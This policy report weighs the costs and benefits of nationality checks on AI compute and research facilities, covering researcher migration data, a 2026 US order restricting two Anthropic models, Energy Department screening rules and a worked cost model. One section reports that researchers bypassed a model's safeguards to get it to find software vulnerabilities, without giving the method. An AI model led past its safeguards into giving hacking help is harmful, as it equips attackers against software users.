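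The calculation assumes the scientist would have done equally useful work in either place. It may not hold for moves to China, because its averages cover every destination, and more of the emigrants in mathematics, physics and medicine went to Europe than to Asia. Patent citations also leave out teaching, taxes and companies founded. The Quincy Institute points out that even students who later go home first spend years producing papers and patents in American institutions.

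A scientist's move can also benefit other researchers in the destination country. Ru and colleagues found that researchers in China who wrote a first paper with a returnee improved on a citation-based score by about 8% that year and 15% three years later. At a typical institution, one additional returnee was associated with a 17% gain even among local scientists who had never worked with one. The 17% gain seems too large for one person to have caused. An institution that can recruit from Stanford is probably also buying equipment and hiring other good people. The gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics, and were weak or absent in the life sciences.

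Averages also hide the few people who matter most. One of the ten AI researchers who returned in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample was Yang Zhilin, who earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI in China, which has since raised more than a billion dollars and released the Kimi models, among the best that anyone can download and adapt. In all, two of the ten who returned founded companies, compared with three of the 87 who stayed.

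No source says that screening drove Yang away, and he might have gone home under any policy. But his case shows why a count of departures is a poor measure of the loss. A policy that caused only a handful of departures could still lose the United States a great deal if his was one of them. The country has recovered some of the benefit of his work, since many American start-ups build on Kimi and other Chinese models, but patent citations would capture almost none of this.

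For most of science, though, the students who stay away probably matter more than the scientists who leave. *Creating and Connecting US and China Science* estimates that China-born researchers in the United States contributed to 27% of papers with an American address in 2018, and nearly all of them arrived through universities. In 2020, 5,730 students from China on temporary visas earned American doctorates in science and engineering. Most of them would have enrolled before the tensions began. If enrolment then fell by 15%, about 860 fewer would graduate each year. At the current five-year stay rate of 83%, the United States would have about 700 fewer scientists from each year's intake.

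By comparison, moves to China in 2019–2021 exceeded the earlier trend by about 100 a year. The ratio of seven to one is very rough, because the 100 excludes departures to other countries and the 15% estimate covers all ethnically Chinese students, not only Chinese citizens. If Flynn and colleagues are right about perceived hostility, screening rules account for only part of the 700.

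## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two AI models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans, and the department withdrew the order on 30 June. The order is the closest thing yet to a real-world trial of nationality checks on advanced AI, though it lasted only 18 days and covered a mass-market product rather than research computers.

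### What the order required

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, particularly for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic provided it only to a small number of partner organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. This one applied worldwide, which was unprecedented according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Unlike the ordinary deemed-export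 rule, it applied regardless of a person's home country, so Anthropic needed a licence for a Canadian as well as for a Chinese citizen.

Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national". Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department relied on the export regulations' narrower definition of a foreign person. Under that definition, a Chinese engineer with permanent residence could in principle still have used Fable 5, but a British colleague on a work visa could not.

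Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick worried that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). One of the legal provisions he cited concerns military intelligence users from specific countries, yet the order covered citizens of every foreign country. A worldwide bar makes evasion harder, since a Russian officer could otherwise sign up as a Canadian, but it works only if the company can tell foreign nationals from Americans.

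### Why a partial bar became a total one

Anthropic could not bar only the foreign nationals among its users. It wrote that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", and the order took effect immediately. An online service typically knows a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, none of which establishes citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off an American working in Paris and left the models open to an Indian doctoral student in Boston, whom the order covered.

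Business customers were even harder to screen, because many reach a model through their own software and the provider may see only the company's account. The American law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in its advisory *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the rule could extend to foreign employees who used the models indirectly, through coding tools or automated agents. A programmer in Toronto might use one of the models through an account registered in New York without knowing which model it was. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed nationality records from its business customers as well as from individual users.

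The threat of punishment also made a complete shutdown Anthropic's safest choice, because the company could not tell who was American. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties if the company refused to comply. Wrongly turning away an American would have lost Anthropic only revenue and goodwill.

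Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that shutting down access may have served a political purpose, so technical limits may not fully explain the decision. The shutdown of Mythos 5 is harder to explain than that of Fable 5, because Anthropic could perhaps have asked its few partner organisations to confirm which of their employees were American. Its statements gave no separate reason for Mythos 5. With a few months' notice, Anthropic might also have built a passport check for Fable 5. The shutdown is therefore better evidence of the effects of a nationality rule imposed overnight than of one that gives providers time to prepare.

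### The dispute over Fable 5's safeguards

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, which left export controls as a last resort.

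Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the technique narrow and said it had revealed a small number of minor flaws that were already known. It later reported that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. It added that government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Anthropic wanted its product back and Sacks was defending the government's decision. The government did not publish its technical evidence with the order, so outsiders could not tell which side was right.

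Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if a bypass might give foreign attackers a dangerous capability, officials can stop access first and settle the technical merits later. That is a reasonable case for having acted quickly, but it doesn't explain why access should depend on nationality, since a bypass works just as well for an American criminal.

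A new filter, not a nationality check, ended the dispute. Anthropic trained the filter, which by its own account blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the department then lifted the order. The order probably involved nationality because export law, which allowed the department to act within hours, regulates what companies release to foreigners.

Anthropic's relations with the government were also unusually bad. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, and Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The episode may partly reflect that quarrel, which makes it a poorer guide to how routine screening would work.

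### What happened to Anthropic's foreign employees

The order barred foreign employees from using models that some of them had helped build. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic did finish its new filter before the order ended, but it gave no figures for how many employees lost access or how much work they had to postpone.

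Work visa approvals give a rough idea of scale. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the immigration service approved 219 people at Anthropic for H-1B visas, a common work visa for skilled foreigners, between fiscal 2021 and 2026. Some of them may since have left or become permanent residents, and the figure omits foreign staff on other visas.

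These employees were the first to get permission to use Mythos 5. On 26 June, in a letter that Reddie quotes, Lutnick ended the licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. After two weeks, the department had largely stopped using nationality to decide who could use Mythos 5 and was relying on the employer instead. A French engineer, for example, could use the model only if they worked for Anthropic or a listed organisation.

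The government took a similar approach with OpenAI. Semafor reported that the White House had asked the company to limit its next model to government-approved users. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6 and the users as vetted partners.

### Proposals for the rest of the industry

Officials had apparently considered a broader rule barring foreign employees at all American AI laboratories from the most advanced models, according to reporting by The Information cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Industry objections kept the idea out of a 2 June executive order, which set up voluntary government reviews of new models before release. This account rests on one outlet's reporting, but it is consistent with what OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, reportedly told staff after the Anthropic letter. He said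 OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere.

Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, an early reaction, went too far in suggesting that applying the same rule to every laboratory might make it illegal to develop such models at all because so many foreigners work on them. Permanent residents are exempt, and the department can grant licences. But while a laboratory waited for those licences, it would have to keep part of its technical staff away from its main product.

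The government had also offered a less drastic option. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued a week before the letter, is mainly about the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The help it lists includes "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats and improving the security of data centres. The memorandum does not require companies to accept this help, and its section on vetting does not mention nationality.

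Just Security argues that such help could let foreign employees keep working on advanced models. In California, where most of the leading laboratories are based, an employer that orders an outside background report must tell the worker what the inquiry covers and let the worker request a copy, which makes confidential counterintelligence checks difficult. If the government did the checking, it could keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation. But a worker who lost access because of secret evidence might have no way to correct a mistake.

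Worry about foreign staff continued after the two models were restored. In a securities filing that autumn, Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", according to Rahman. Companies list many possible risks in such filings, so the warning is evidence of concern at Anthropic, not of a government plan.

### Costs that nobody measured

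No published study appears to have measured what users or researchers lost because of the shutdown. Anthropic said the model reached hundreds of millions of people, but that figure doesn't show how many relied on it for research, or what they would have done with it in those 18 days. The company's other models stayed available, so for many users the loss was the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model, which would have been hard to notice only three days after release.

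At least one customer, the American legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June and asked a court to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that could call the two models, work out which foreign employees could reach them, and keep records of when access stopped. According to The State of AI, the sudden loss of access led allied governments and companies abroad to renew their calls for AI that the US government could not switch off.

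One problem outlasted the order. Anthropic says its new filter more often flags harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which affects users of every nationality. But this problem came from settling the dispute over safeguards, and a nationality check would not normally cause it.

### How research computers would differ

A shared research cluster would probably not have to shut down in the same way. Its users usually apply for accounts through a university or laboratory that knows who employs them and often holds their visa papers. The operator could check nationality before opening an account, and delay or refuse some applicants without affecting other users. The burden would then fall almost entirely on foreign researchers, and it might last longer because American users would have much less reason to complain than Anthropic's customers did.

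Even with registration, an approved researcher can run a job for a colleague whom the operator has refused, much as a company's software can pass on requests from employees whom Anthropic never sees. A rule that took effect overnight could also lock out any foreign engineers who maintain the cluster, as happened to Anthropic's staff.

It is also unclear whether export law covers this kind of use. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review expresses doubt that answering a foreigner's question releases either. The user never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy. The department could reply that a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train another on its answers, a practice known as distillation. But the essay points out that engineers can also, with much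 effort, reconstruct source code from object code, and the deemed-export rule still excludes object code.

BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations, so they probably don't cover a foreign researcher who only runs calculations on someone else's processors. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to close this gap by extending export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Without such a law, an export order against foreign users of a private cluster would be open to much the same challenge that Legion brought.

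## What nationality checks on AI compute would cost

If a research cluster checked nationality before opening accounts, most American users could start work almost at once. Most of the harm would come from the closer review of some applications, and would depend on how many people were reviewed this way, how long they waited and how many gave up and left. Nobody appears to have published these numbers for an AI cluster, so an estimate has to draw on surveys of AI researchers and on the experience of the US Energy Department, which already screens foreign users of its laboratories.

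### How many AI researchers are foreign persons

Most figures on the nationality of AI researchers are based on where they went to university, because CVs list degrees but seldom citizenship. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race*, published in March 2026, took a random sample of 600 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and traced the education of almost 4,000 authors. Among those at American institutions, roughly 35% had a first degree from China and roughly 35% had one from the United States, so about 65% had begun their studies abroad.

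That proportion has changed little since 2019. In that year's sample, according to Sheehan and Zhuang, 31% of authors at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States and 27% in China, so about 69% had earned it abroad.

Studies differ on whether the Chinese share rose or fell between 2022 and 2025. A Paulson Institute study cited by KrASIA put it at 38% in 2022, which would mean a slight fall by 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's study of more than 10,000 authors found that it rose by four percentage points over the same period. The larger sample is probably more reliable, but either way the share is more than a third.

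The Economist warns that the conference may not represent the whole field. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many leading American researchers work at companies that publish little. Company figures vary widely. Of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. A leaked list of researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" described half of them as coming from China. For a shared cluster, conference authors are probably a better guide than company staff, because most users would be academics who publish.

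The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, published in January 2025, classed 154 fields of study as relevant to AI and found that non-citizens earned 59% of American doctorates in those fields in 2022. (The report's summary gives the share as "nearly half", which doesn't match the detailed figures.) Non-citizens also earned between 40% and 60% of the master's degrees in recent years, but only 11% of the bachelor's degrees in 2022.

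The 154 fields include chemical and mechanical engineering, so many of these graduates will never work on AI. The share in computer science alone seems similar. Senator Martin Heinrich put it at 60% of doctorates in a February 2025 hearing of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*.

None of these measures gives the share of foreign persons, the group export law covers. Each includes some people the law exempts and leaves out others it covers.

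| Measure | Share | Wrongly includes | Wrongly leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 35% | Chinese graduates who are now US citizens or permanent residents | Foreign persons from every other country, and Chinese citizens who took a first degree elsewhere |
| First degree from outside the US | 65% | Immigrants who are now citizens or permanent residents, and Americans who studied abroad | Foreign persons with an American first degree |
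| Non-citizens among new PhDs | 59% | Permanent residents | Foreign persons who earned their doctorates abroad |

The doctorate figure also describes people at graduation. Some later become permanent residents or citizens, so the share of foreign persons is probably lower among experienced researchers than among new graduates.

In a cluster with users of all ages, a reasonable guess is that about 40% are foreign persons. This assumes that 65% of users took a first degree abroad and that about four in ten of those have since become citizens or permanent residents. The share could be closer to 59% in a university cluster used mainly by doctoral students.

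### How the Energy Department screens its users

The Energy Department runs 17 national laboratories and lets outside researchers use some of their facilities, including several of the world's fastest supercomputers. Its access rules for foreign nationals are the closest existing model for a nationality check on AI compute. The latest version, the department's order *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (31 March 2026), covers remote access as well as visits for unclassified work, so a foreign researcher in Ohio may need approval to log in to a machine in Tennessee.

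The order covers more people than export law does. It defines a foreign national as anyone without US citizenship, so permanent residents need approval too. Birthplace and employer also count. A Canadian citizen born in Shanghai is treated as a national of a "country of risk", the department's term for China and a few other states. So is a Canadian born in Toronto who works for a Chinese university. If someone has ties to several countries, the strictest rules apply. The order does not cover naturalised Americans, even those who kept a second citizenship.

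If the researcher from Shanghai wants to use one of the department's supercomputers, they fill in a questionnaire for people linked to countries of risk. Most other foreign researchers instead submit a CV that lists every job since the age of 18 and has no gaps in the past ten years. The laboratory then enters the Shanghai researcher's request in a central database, and counterintelligence staff ask other government agencies whether they hold information on the person. The department calls this an indices check and advises laboratories to submit the request at least 45 days before the work starts. Only a US citizen may give final approval.

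Approval lasts at most two years for someone from a country the department considers sensitive. Other foreign nationals can get up to four years if they stay away from sensitive subjects and restricted areas. An indices check is valid for two years, and the database automatically requests a new one before the old one expires.

The department has relaxed some of these steps for outside researchers who use its open facilities. They skip an extra review that otherwise applies when people from countries of risk work on certain emerging technologies. Researchers from sensitive countries that are not countries of risk may also start work before their indices check is complete, but the researcher from Shanghai has to wait for it.

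The rules are much stricter at the three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia). A law passed in December 2024 bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the labs' non-public areas, unless a senior official certifies to Congress that admitting the person serves national security.

### Counts of foreign users

Citizens of China and Russia made up about a fifth of foreign users at US Department of Energy (DOE) laboratories in fiscal 2023, or more than 8,000 of about 40,000 (Ambrose, 2024, *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia from Accessing DOE Labs*).

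Other counts look very different. RealClearInvestigations' *US Adversaries Visited Sensitive Labs Under Biden* (2026) gives a three-year total from the office of Senator Joni Ernst. The Washington Times (2026) and MeriTalk report a much smaller figure, which senators cited in a letter to the energy secretary. A later letter, published by the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026), breaks down the Energy Department's fiscal 2025 data by type of access.

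| Period | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 to August 2024 | 28,028 | Chinese nationals who had access over three years | RealClearInvestigations |
| Fiscal 2023 | Over 8,000 | Chinese and Russian citizens granted access | Ambrose |
| Fiscal 2024 | 3,200 | Chinese nationals approved, excluding permanent residents | The Washington Times, MeriTalk |
| Fiscal 2025 | About 2,100 | Chinese nationals employed at the laboratories | Office of Senator Mike Lee |
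| Fiscal 2025 | About 1,300 | Long-term research assignments | Office of Senator Mike Lee |
| Fiscal 2025 | About 1,900 | Short visits | Office of Senator Mike Lee |
| Fiscal 2025 | Over 5,000 | Uses of open facilities, in person or remotely | Office of Senator Mike Lee |

The three-year total works out to about 9,300 a year, roughly consistent with the count for fiscal 2023. The figure of 3,200 is so much lower partly because it leaves out permanent residents. It may also leave out employees and users of the open facilities, since the assignments and short visits in fiscal 2025 alone add up to about 3,200. The last row counts uses rather than people, so a physicist who logged in for four projects might appear four times. None of the figures shows how many Chinese researchers used the department's supercomputers, which would matter most for AI.

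### The department's objection to a ban

Some members of Congress want to bar Chinese citizens from all 17 laboratories. When the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed such a ban in June 2024, exempting permanent residents, the department told Ambrose that the ban "would have a significant impact on our national laboratories". The Biden White House also opposed a narrower ban at the weapons laboratories, arguing that it would limit discussions with Chinese and Russian experts on preventing the spread of weapons, and that existing screening dealt with threatening visitors. Congress enacted a ban at those laboratories anyway.

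The department took a similar view under President Trump. Its head of intelligence, Jay Tilden, told a House subcommittee that China actively exploits American science, but he recommended rules that fit the risk over "blanket prohibitions" (*Testimony of Jay Tilden*, 2025). He also said that attracting the world's most skilled scientists to the laboratories was "crucial to win the race on AI". His view carries some weight because he was responsible for catching spies there, but the department depends on foreign staff and has an interest in keeping them. In these statements, neither administration estimated how much research would be lost under a ban.

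### A worked example

The table shows how costs would add up if a shared AI cluster introduced a nationality check for all of its 10,000 users at once. Every value in it is an assumption chosen for illustration.

| Symbol | Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Users | 10,000 |
| f | Share of users who are foreign persons | 40% |
| r | Share of foreign persons who need an individual review | 30% |
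| k | Cost of checking one user's documents | $50 |
| v | Cost of one individual review | $2,000 |
| d | Wait for a review | 62 days |
| b | Share of a person's work that the wait blocks | 50% |
| w | Cost of employing one person for a year | $150,000 |
| q | Share of reviewed people who leave because of the check | 2% |
| L | Loss from one departure | $500,000 |

The operator has to check everyone's documents, including Americans', because it can't otherwise tell who is foreign. At $50 each, the checks cost $0.5 million. They identify 4,000 foreign persons, of whom 1,200 (30%) need an individual review. At $2,000 each, the reviews cost $2.4 million.

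These 1,200 people then wait 62 days, the average for all American export licences in 2025. They can do half of their normal work during that time, so each loses the equivalent of 31 days, worth about $12,700 at a yearly cost of $150,000 per person. The total is $15.3 million.

Finally, 2% of the 1,200, or 24 people, leave the country because of the check. At $500,000 each, their departures cost $12 million. The four amounts add up to $30.2 million.

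The same calculation as a formula, where n is the number of people reviewed and C the total cost, is:

n = N × f × r

C = (N × k) + n × (v + b × w × d/365 + q × L)

The operator would spend $2.9 million on document checks and reviews, less than a tenth of the total. Researchers, their employers and the country would bear the rest, so a government that looked only at the programme's budget would greatly underestimate the cost.

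The $30.2 million is about 2% of the cost of employing all 10,000 people for a year, but the loss for each of the 1,200 people under review is almost $25,000, or about a sixth of a year's employment cost.

### Weak points in the assumptions

The dollar value assigned to a departure is the most uncertain input. Studies of emigrants have measured lost patent citations but haven't converted the loss into dollars. The $500,000 in the example is a little over three years' employment cost. That would be far too much for a student who was about to go home anyway and far too little for someone who went on to found a leading AI company abroad.

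How much work a delay blocks depends on the person. A two-month wait may hardly affect a theorist, but it may leave a doctoral student whose thesis consists of training large models with little else to do. If the wait blocked 80% of people's work instead of 50%, its cost would rise from $15.3 million to $24.5 million. That cost would fall if researchers could rent processors elsewhere, although the rent would then be another cost of the check.

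Employment cost is also only a stand-in for the value of research. It understates the loss when one person's delay holds up a whole team, for example because only that person can run the training code.

The formula is right not to count the computer time that the waiting researchers would have used. Busy clusters have queues, so other users would take most of those hours and finish their work slightly sooner, which would offset a small part of the loss.

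### Changing the wait and the departure rate

With the other assumptions unchanged, each extra day of waiting costs about $247,000, and each extra percentage point of departures costs $6 million, about the same as 24 days of waiting. The table shows the total cost for different combinations of the two.

| Wait | Nobody leaves | 2% leave | 5% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | $6.6m | $18.6m | $36.6m |
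| 45 days | $14.0m | $26.0m | $44.0m |
| 62 days | $18.2m | $30.2m | $48.2m |
| 180 days | $47.3m | $59.3m | $77.3m |

The other three waits also have some basis in existing systems. Visas Mantis checks averaged about 15 days in late 2004, the Energy Department advises its laboratories to allow 45 days, and most companies in the small CSIS survey reported that licence reviews took more than 180 days on average.

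The departure rate is harder to judge because it should include only people who leave because of the check. The leading Chinese AI researchers tracked by Sheehan and Zhuang returned to China at a rate of just under 2% a year. If 2% of reviewed people left, a single check would drive away about as large a share as normally returns in a year. That is a large effect for a two-month delay, but it is plausible if researchers take the check as a sign that they are unwelcome. A rate of 5% would equal almost three years of returns and seems unlikely unless many applicants were refused.

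In The Economist's figures, 12% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad had returned to China by 2019, and 28% had by 2025. That rise of 16 percentage points is not a sound estimate of the effect of a check, even a rough one, because the two years again cover different authors, who had studied in several countries, and China itself had become more attractive to researchers in between.

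Official obstacles appear to influence whether foreign-born researchers leave. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that more than half of the non-citizens with AI doctorates who left the United States said immigration problems were relevant to their decision. Among those still in the country, 60% reported immigration difficulties, compared with 12% of their counterparts in other countries. Losing access to one computer is less serious than losing a visa, so these figures suggest that nationality checks on compute would lead some researchers to leave, but not how many.

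An operator can cut the cost of waiting without speeding up any reviews. If researchers applied 45 days before they were due to start, as the Energy Department recommends, only 17 days of a 62-day wait would fall after their start date, and the total would drop from $30.2 million to $19.1 million. If they could start work during the review, as the department allows for some nationalities, waiting would cost nothing and the total would be $14.9 million. It would probably be even lower, since fewer people would have a reason to leave.

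### Who would need a review

The number of people reviewed affects the total as much as the length of the wait does. The assumed share of foreign persons who need a review, 30%, lies between two rough estimates. Chinese and Russian citizens made up about 20% of foreign users at the Energy Department's laboratories. The proportion would be higher in AI. In The Economist's sample, 35% of authors at American institutions had a first degree from China and 65% had one from any foreign country, so more than half of the foreign-educated researchers came from China.

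| People who need a review | Number | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of foreign persons | 800 | $20.3m |
| 30% of foreign persons | 1,200 | $30.2m |
| 54% of foreign persons | 2,160 | $53.9m |
| Everyone with a first degree from China, whatever their citizenship | 3,500 | $87.1m |

The third row is probably the most realistic for a rule that sends every Chinese citizen to individual review. The last row would include naturalised Americans, whom neither export law nor the Energy Department's order covers. It shows how expensive a check could become if an operator judged people by origin because that was easier than establishing their legal status.

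The total cost also depends on how the operator defines "foreign." If it counted permanent residents as foreign, as the Energy Department does, the foreign share might rise from 40% to 50%, and the total to $37.6 million. At a university cluster where 59% of users were foreign persons, the total would be $44.3 million.

### Repeat checks and people who never apply

The example describes the first round of checks, when every existing user must be checked. The Energy Department avoided much of this cost when it tightened its rules in March 2026, because people who were already approved did not need a new review until their approval came up for renewal. If a cluster did the same, mainly new users would have to wait. If a quarter of its users were new each year, the cost would be about $7.5 million a year.

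Renewals would add to this. Reviewing the same 1,200 people again every two years would cost $1.2 million a year. If the operator suspended their accounts until each new review was complete, lost work would add another $7.6 million a year, about six times the cost of the reviews themselves.

The formula leaves out researchers who never apply. A student choosing between Pittsburgh and Toronto may pick Toronto after hearing that Chinese students in Pittsburgh wait two months for a computer account. Universities may also turn people away to avoid trouble. The Economist reported that in 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked it to document its researchers' ties to institutions in China.

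Even a modest effect of this kind would be expensive. If a quarter of the 1,200 reviewed users were new each year, the cluster would need to recruit about 300 of them annually. Suppose the check put off 5% of these recruits, which is a third of the fall in doctoral enrolment that economists estimated for ethnically Chinese students after 2016. The country would lose 15 researchers a year. At $500,000 each, the loss would be $7.5 million, about as much as all the other yearly costs of checking newcomers. These people would not appear in waiting-time statistics, so an operator could report short waits and few refusals while missing half of the total cost.

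## What the checks would prevent, and when that outweighs the cost

The nationality check in the worked example costs $30.2 million. Whether it is worth the money depends on how much harm it prevents, and there is much less evidence about the harm than about the cost. Some members of Congress think the harm is so large, and individual review so unreliable, that the government should keep out people of certain nationalities.

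### The case for a ban

In January 2026 eleven Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from all 17 national laboratories. They were worried about the Genesis Mission, a federal programme begun two months earlier that uses the laboratories to advance American AI. In their letter (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026), they give three reasons for thinking vetting is not enough. So many Chinese nationals come to the laboratories that the Energy Department's counterintelligence office can't vet them all. China hides its scientists' ties to the Communist Party, so vetting will probably miss those ties. Beijing can also compel even a scientist who has never worked for the government to hand over what they learned.

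The last reason rests partly on China's National Intelligence Law. Two of the senators wrote in a second letter, from the Office of Senator Mike Lee, that this law obliges all Chinese citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services on demand, wherever they live. Anna Puglisi, a former US national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, agreed at a 2025 hearing of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that China can put immense pressure on its citizens at the laboratories.

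If the senators are right, even a perfect background check would fail, because it can only examine the past. A physicist might pass honestly and then, two years later, get a call from an official from her home country who threatens her father's pension. A ban avoids this problem because nobody has to predict who will give in to pressure. It also appeals to people who think admitting a spy is far worse than refusing a harmless scientist, since a government can't recover a secret the way it can reverse a refusal.

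The US Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (GATE Act) would turn this argument into law. It would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, including those already approved, from the laboratories' premises, information and technology. It would exempt US citizens and permanent residents. The energy secretary could grant a waiver after consulting the department's counterintelligence chief and a senior FBI official. To do so, the secretary would have to certify that the benefits of admitting the person outweighed the risks, and explain the decision to six congressional committees.

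Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the laboratories' science during President Trump's first term, supported making refusal the default. He told the Senate hearing that the department had gradually let individual laboratories take over approvals, and that a Chinese employee there might recommend a visiting group from China. Senator Tom Cotton added that China and Russia don't let American scientists into equivalent sites.

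The Senate bill has stalled in committee. A House version followed in August 2026, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026).

### How well the reasons hold up

Every Chinese citizen has a legal duty to help Chinese intelligence, so the duty doesn't help identify the few who would do harm. The law lets Beijing ask for help, but it isn't evidence of how often Beijing asks or how many people agree. The GATE Act's exemption for US permanent residents is also hard to reconcile with the argument, because Chinese citizens with that status have the same duty as those on student visas. The bill's sponsors may think that settling in America weakens Beijing's influence over a person, but then the danger depends on individual circumstances and not only on nationality.

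China's leverage also extends beyond its own citizens. A naturalised American with parents in Nanjing may face the same threats, and money can tempt anyone. Geraldine Richmond, who held a similar post to Dabbar's under President Biden, told the hearing that she had recently received a letter offering her $40,000 for an hour's work. Senator Martin Heinrich said that financial distress was probably the leading sign that someone might be open to recruitment.

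The senators have a stronger case about hidden ties. NIH found many scientists with undisclosed posts and grants in China, and the National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) concluded that nobody has the tools to judge foreign researchers' deeper motives. Still, NIH found some of the hidden posts by comparing grant files with published papers. China can also weaken a ban by secretly recruiting people the ban doesn't cover. Charles Lieber, one of the three scientists convicted in the NIH cases, was born in the United States.

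The shortage of vetters is a reason to hire more of them. The senators didn't say how many people the counterintelligence office can review, but at the $2,000 per review assumed in the worked example, reviewing all 3,200 Chinese nationals approved in fiscal 2024 would cost $6.4 million. Experienced staff are hard to find quickly, but extra staff helped the State Department cut Visas Mantis waits sharply in under two years. The GATE Act could make the shortage worse, since a waiver would take more of senior officials' time than an ordinary review. The act would save work only if the secretary granted very few waivers.

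Cotton's point about reciprocity is a fair complaint, but it concerns what America gets from the relationship and not whether a particular visitor is dangerous. Puglisi, who shares much of the senators' view of the threat, told the committee that "closing our eyes or closing our doors" would only benefit China. Specialists were still arguing about the right balance in November 2026, when Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a debate entitled *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*

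### How many researchers would do harm

The value of a check depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of people in the screened group who would do the harm the check is meant to stop. Nobody has published this rate for foreign researchers. Officials told GAO that the share was small, which could mean 1 in 50 or 1 in 50,000.

Officials often quote a total instead of a base rate. The FBI puts the annual cost of counterfeit goods, pirated software and stolen trade secrets at $225–600 billion, and has used the figure in a bulletin warning universities about China. The National Academies traced it to a 2017 report by the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property. Most of it comes from an assumption that trade-secret theft costs the country 1–3% of its gross domestic product. At 3%, the secrets stolen each year would have to be worth as much as the whole country spends on research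 and development. CSIS put the losses from Chinese cyber espionage in the same period at $20–30 billion a year.

Neither estimate measures theft from universities or government laboratories. The National Academies concluded that claims that American universities give away large amounts of taxpayer-funded research are "by and large groundless".

Court cases provide a minimum estimate of theft. In Kim's study of prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, about 3% of 190 cases, or roughly six in 25 years, alleged theft from academic institutions. American universities awarded 5,730 science and engineering doctorates to Chinese students on temporary visas in 2020, so perhaps 35,000 such students were enrolled at any one time. Even if all six cases had involved these students, prosecutors would have charged about 1 in 140,000 of them each year, or 1 in 70,000 over two years, the maximum length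 of an Energy Department approval for someone from China.

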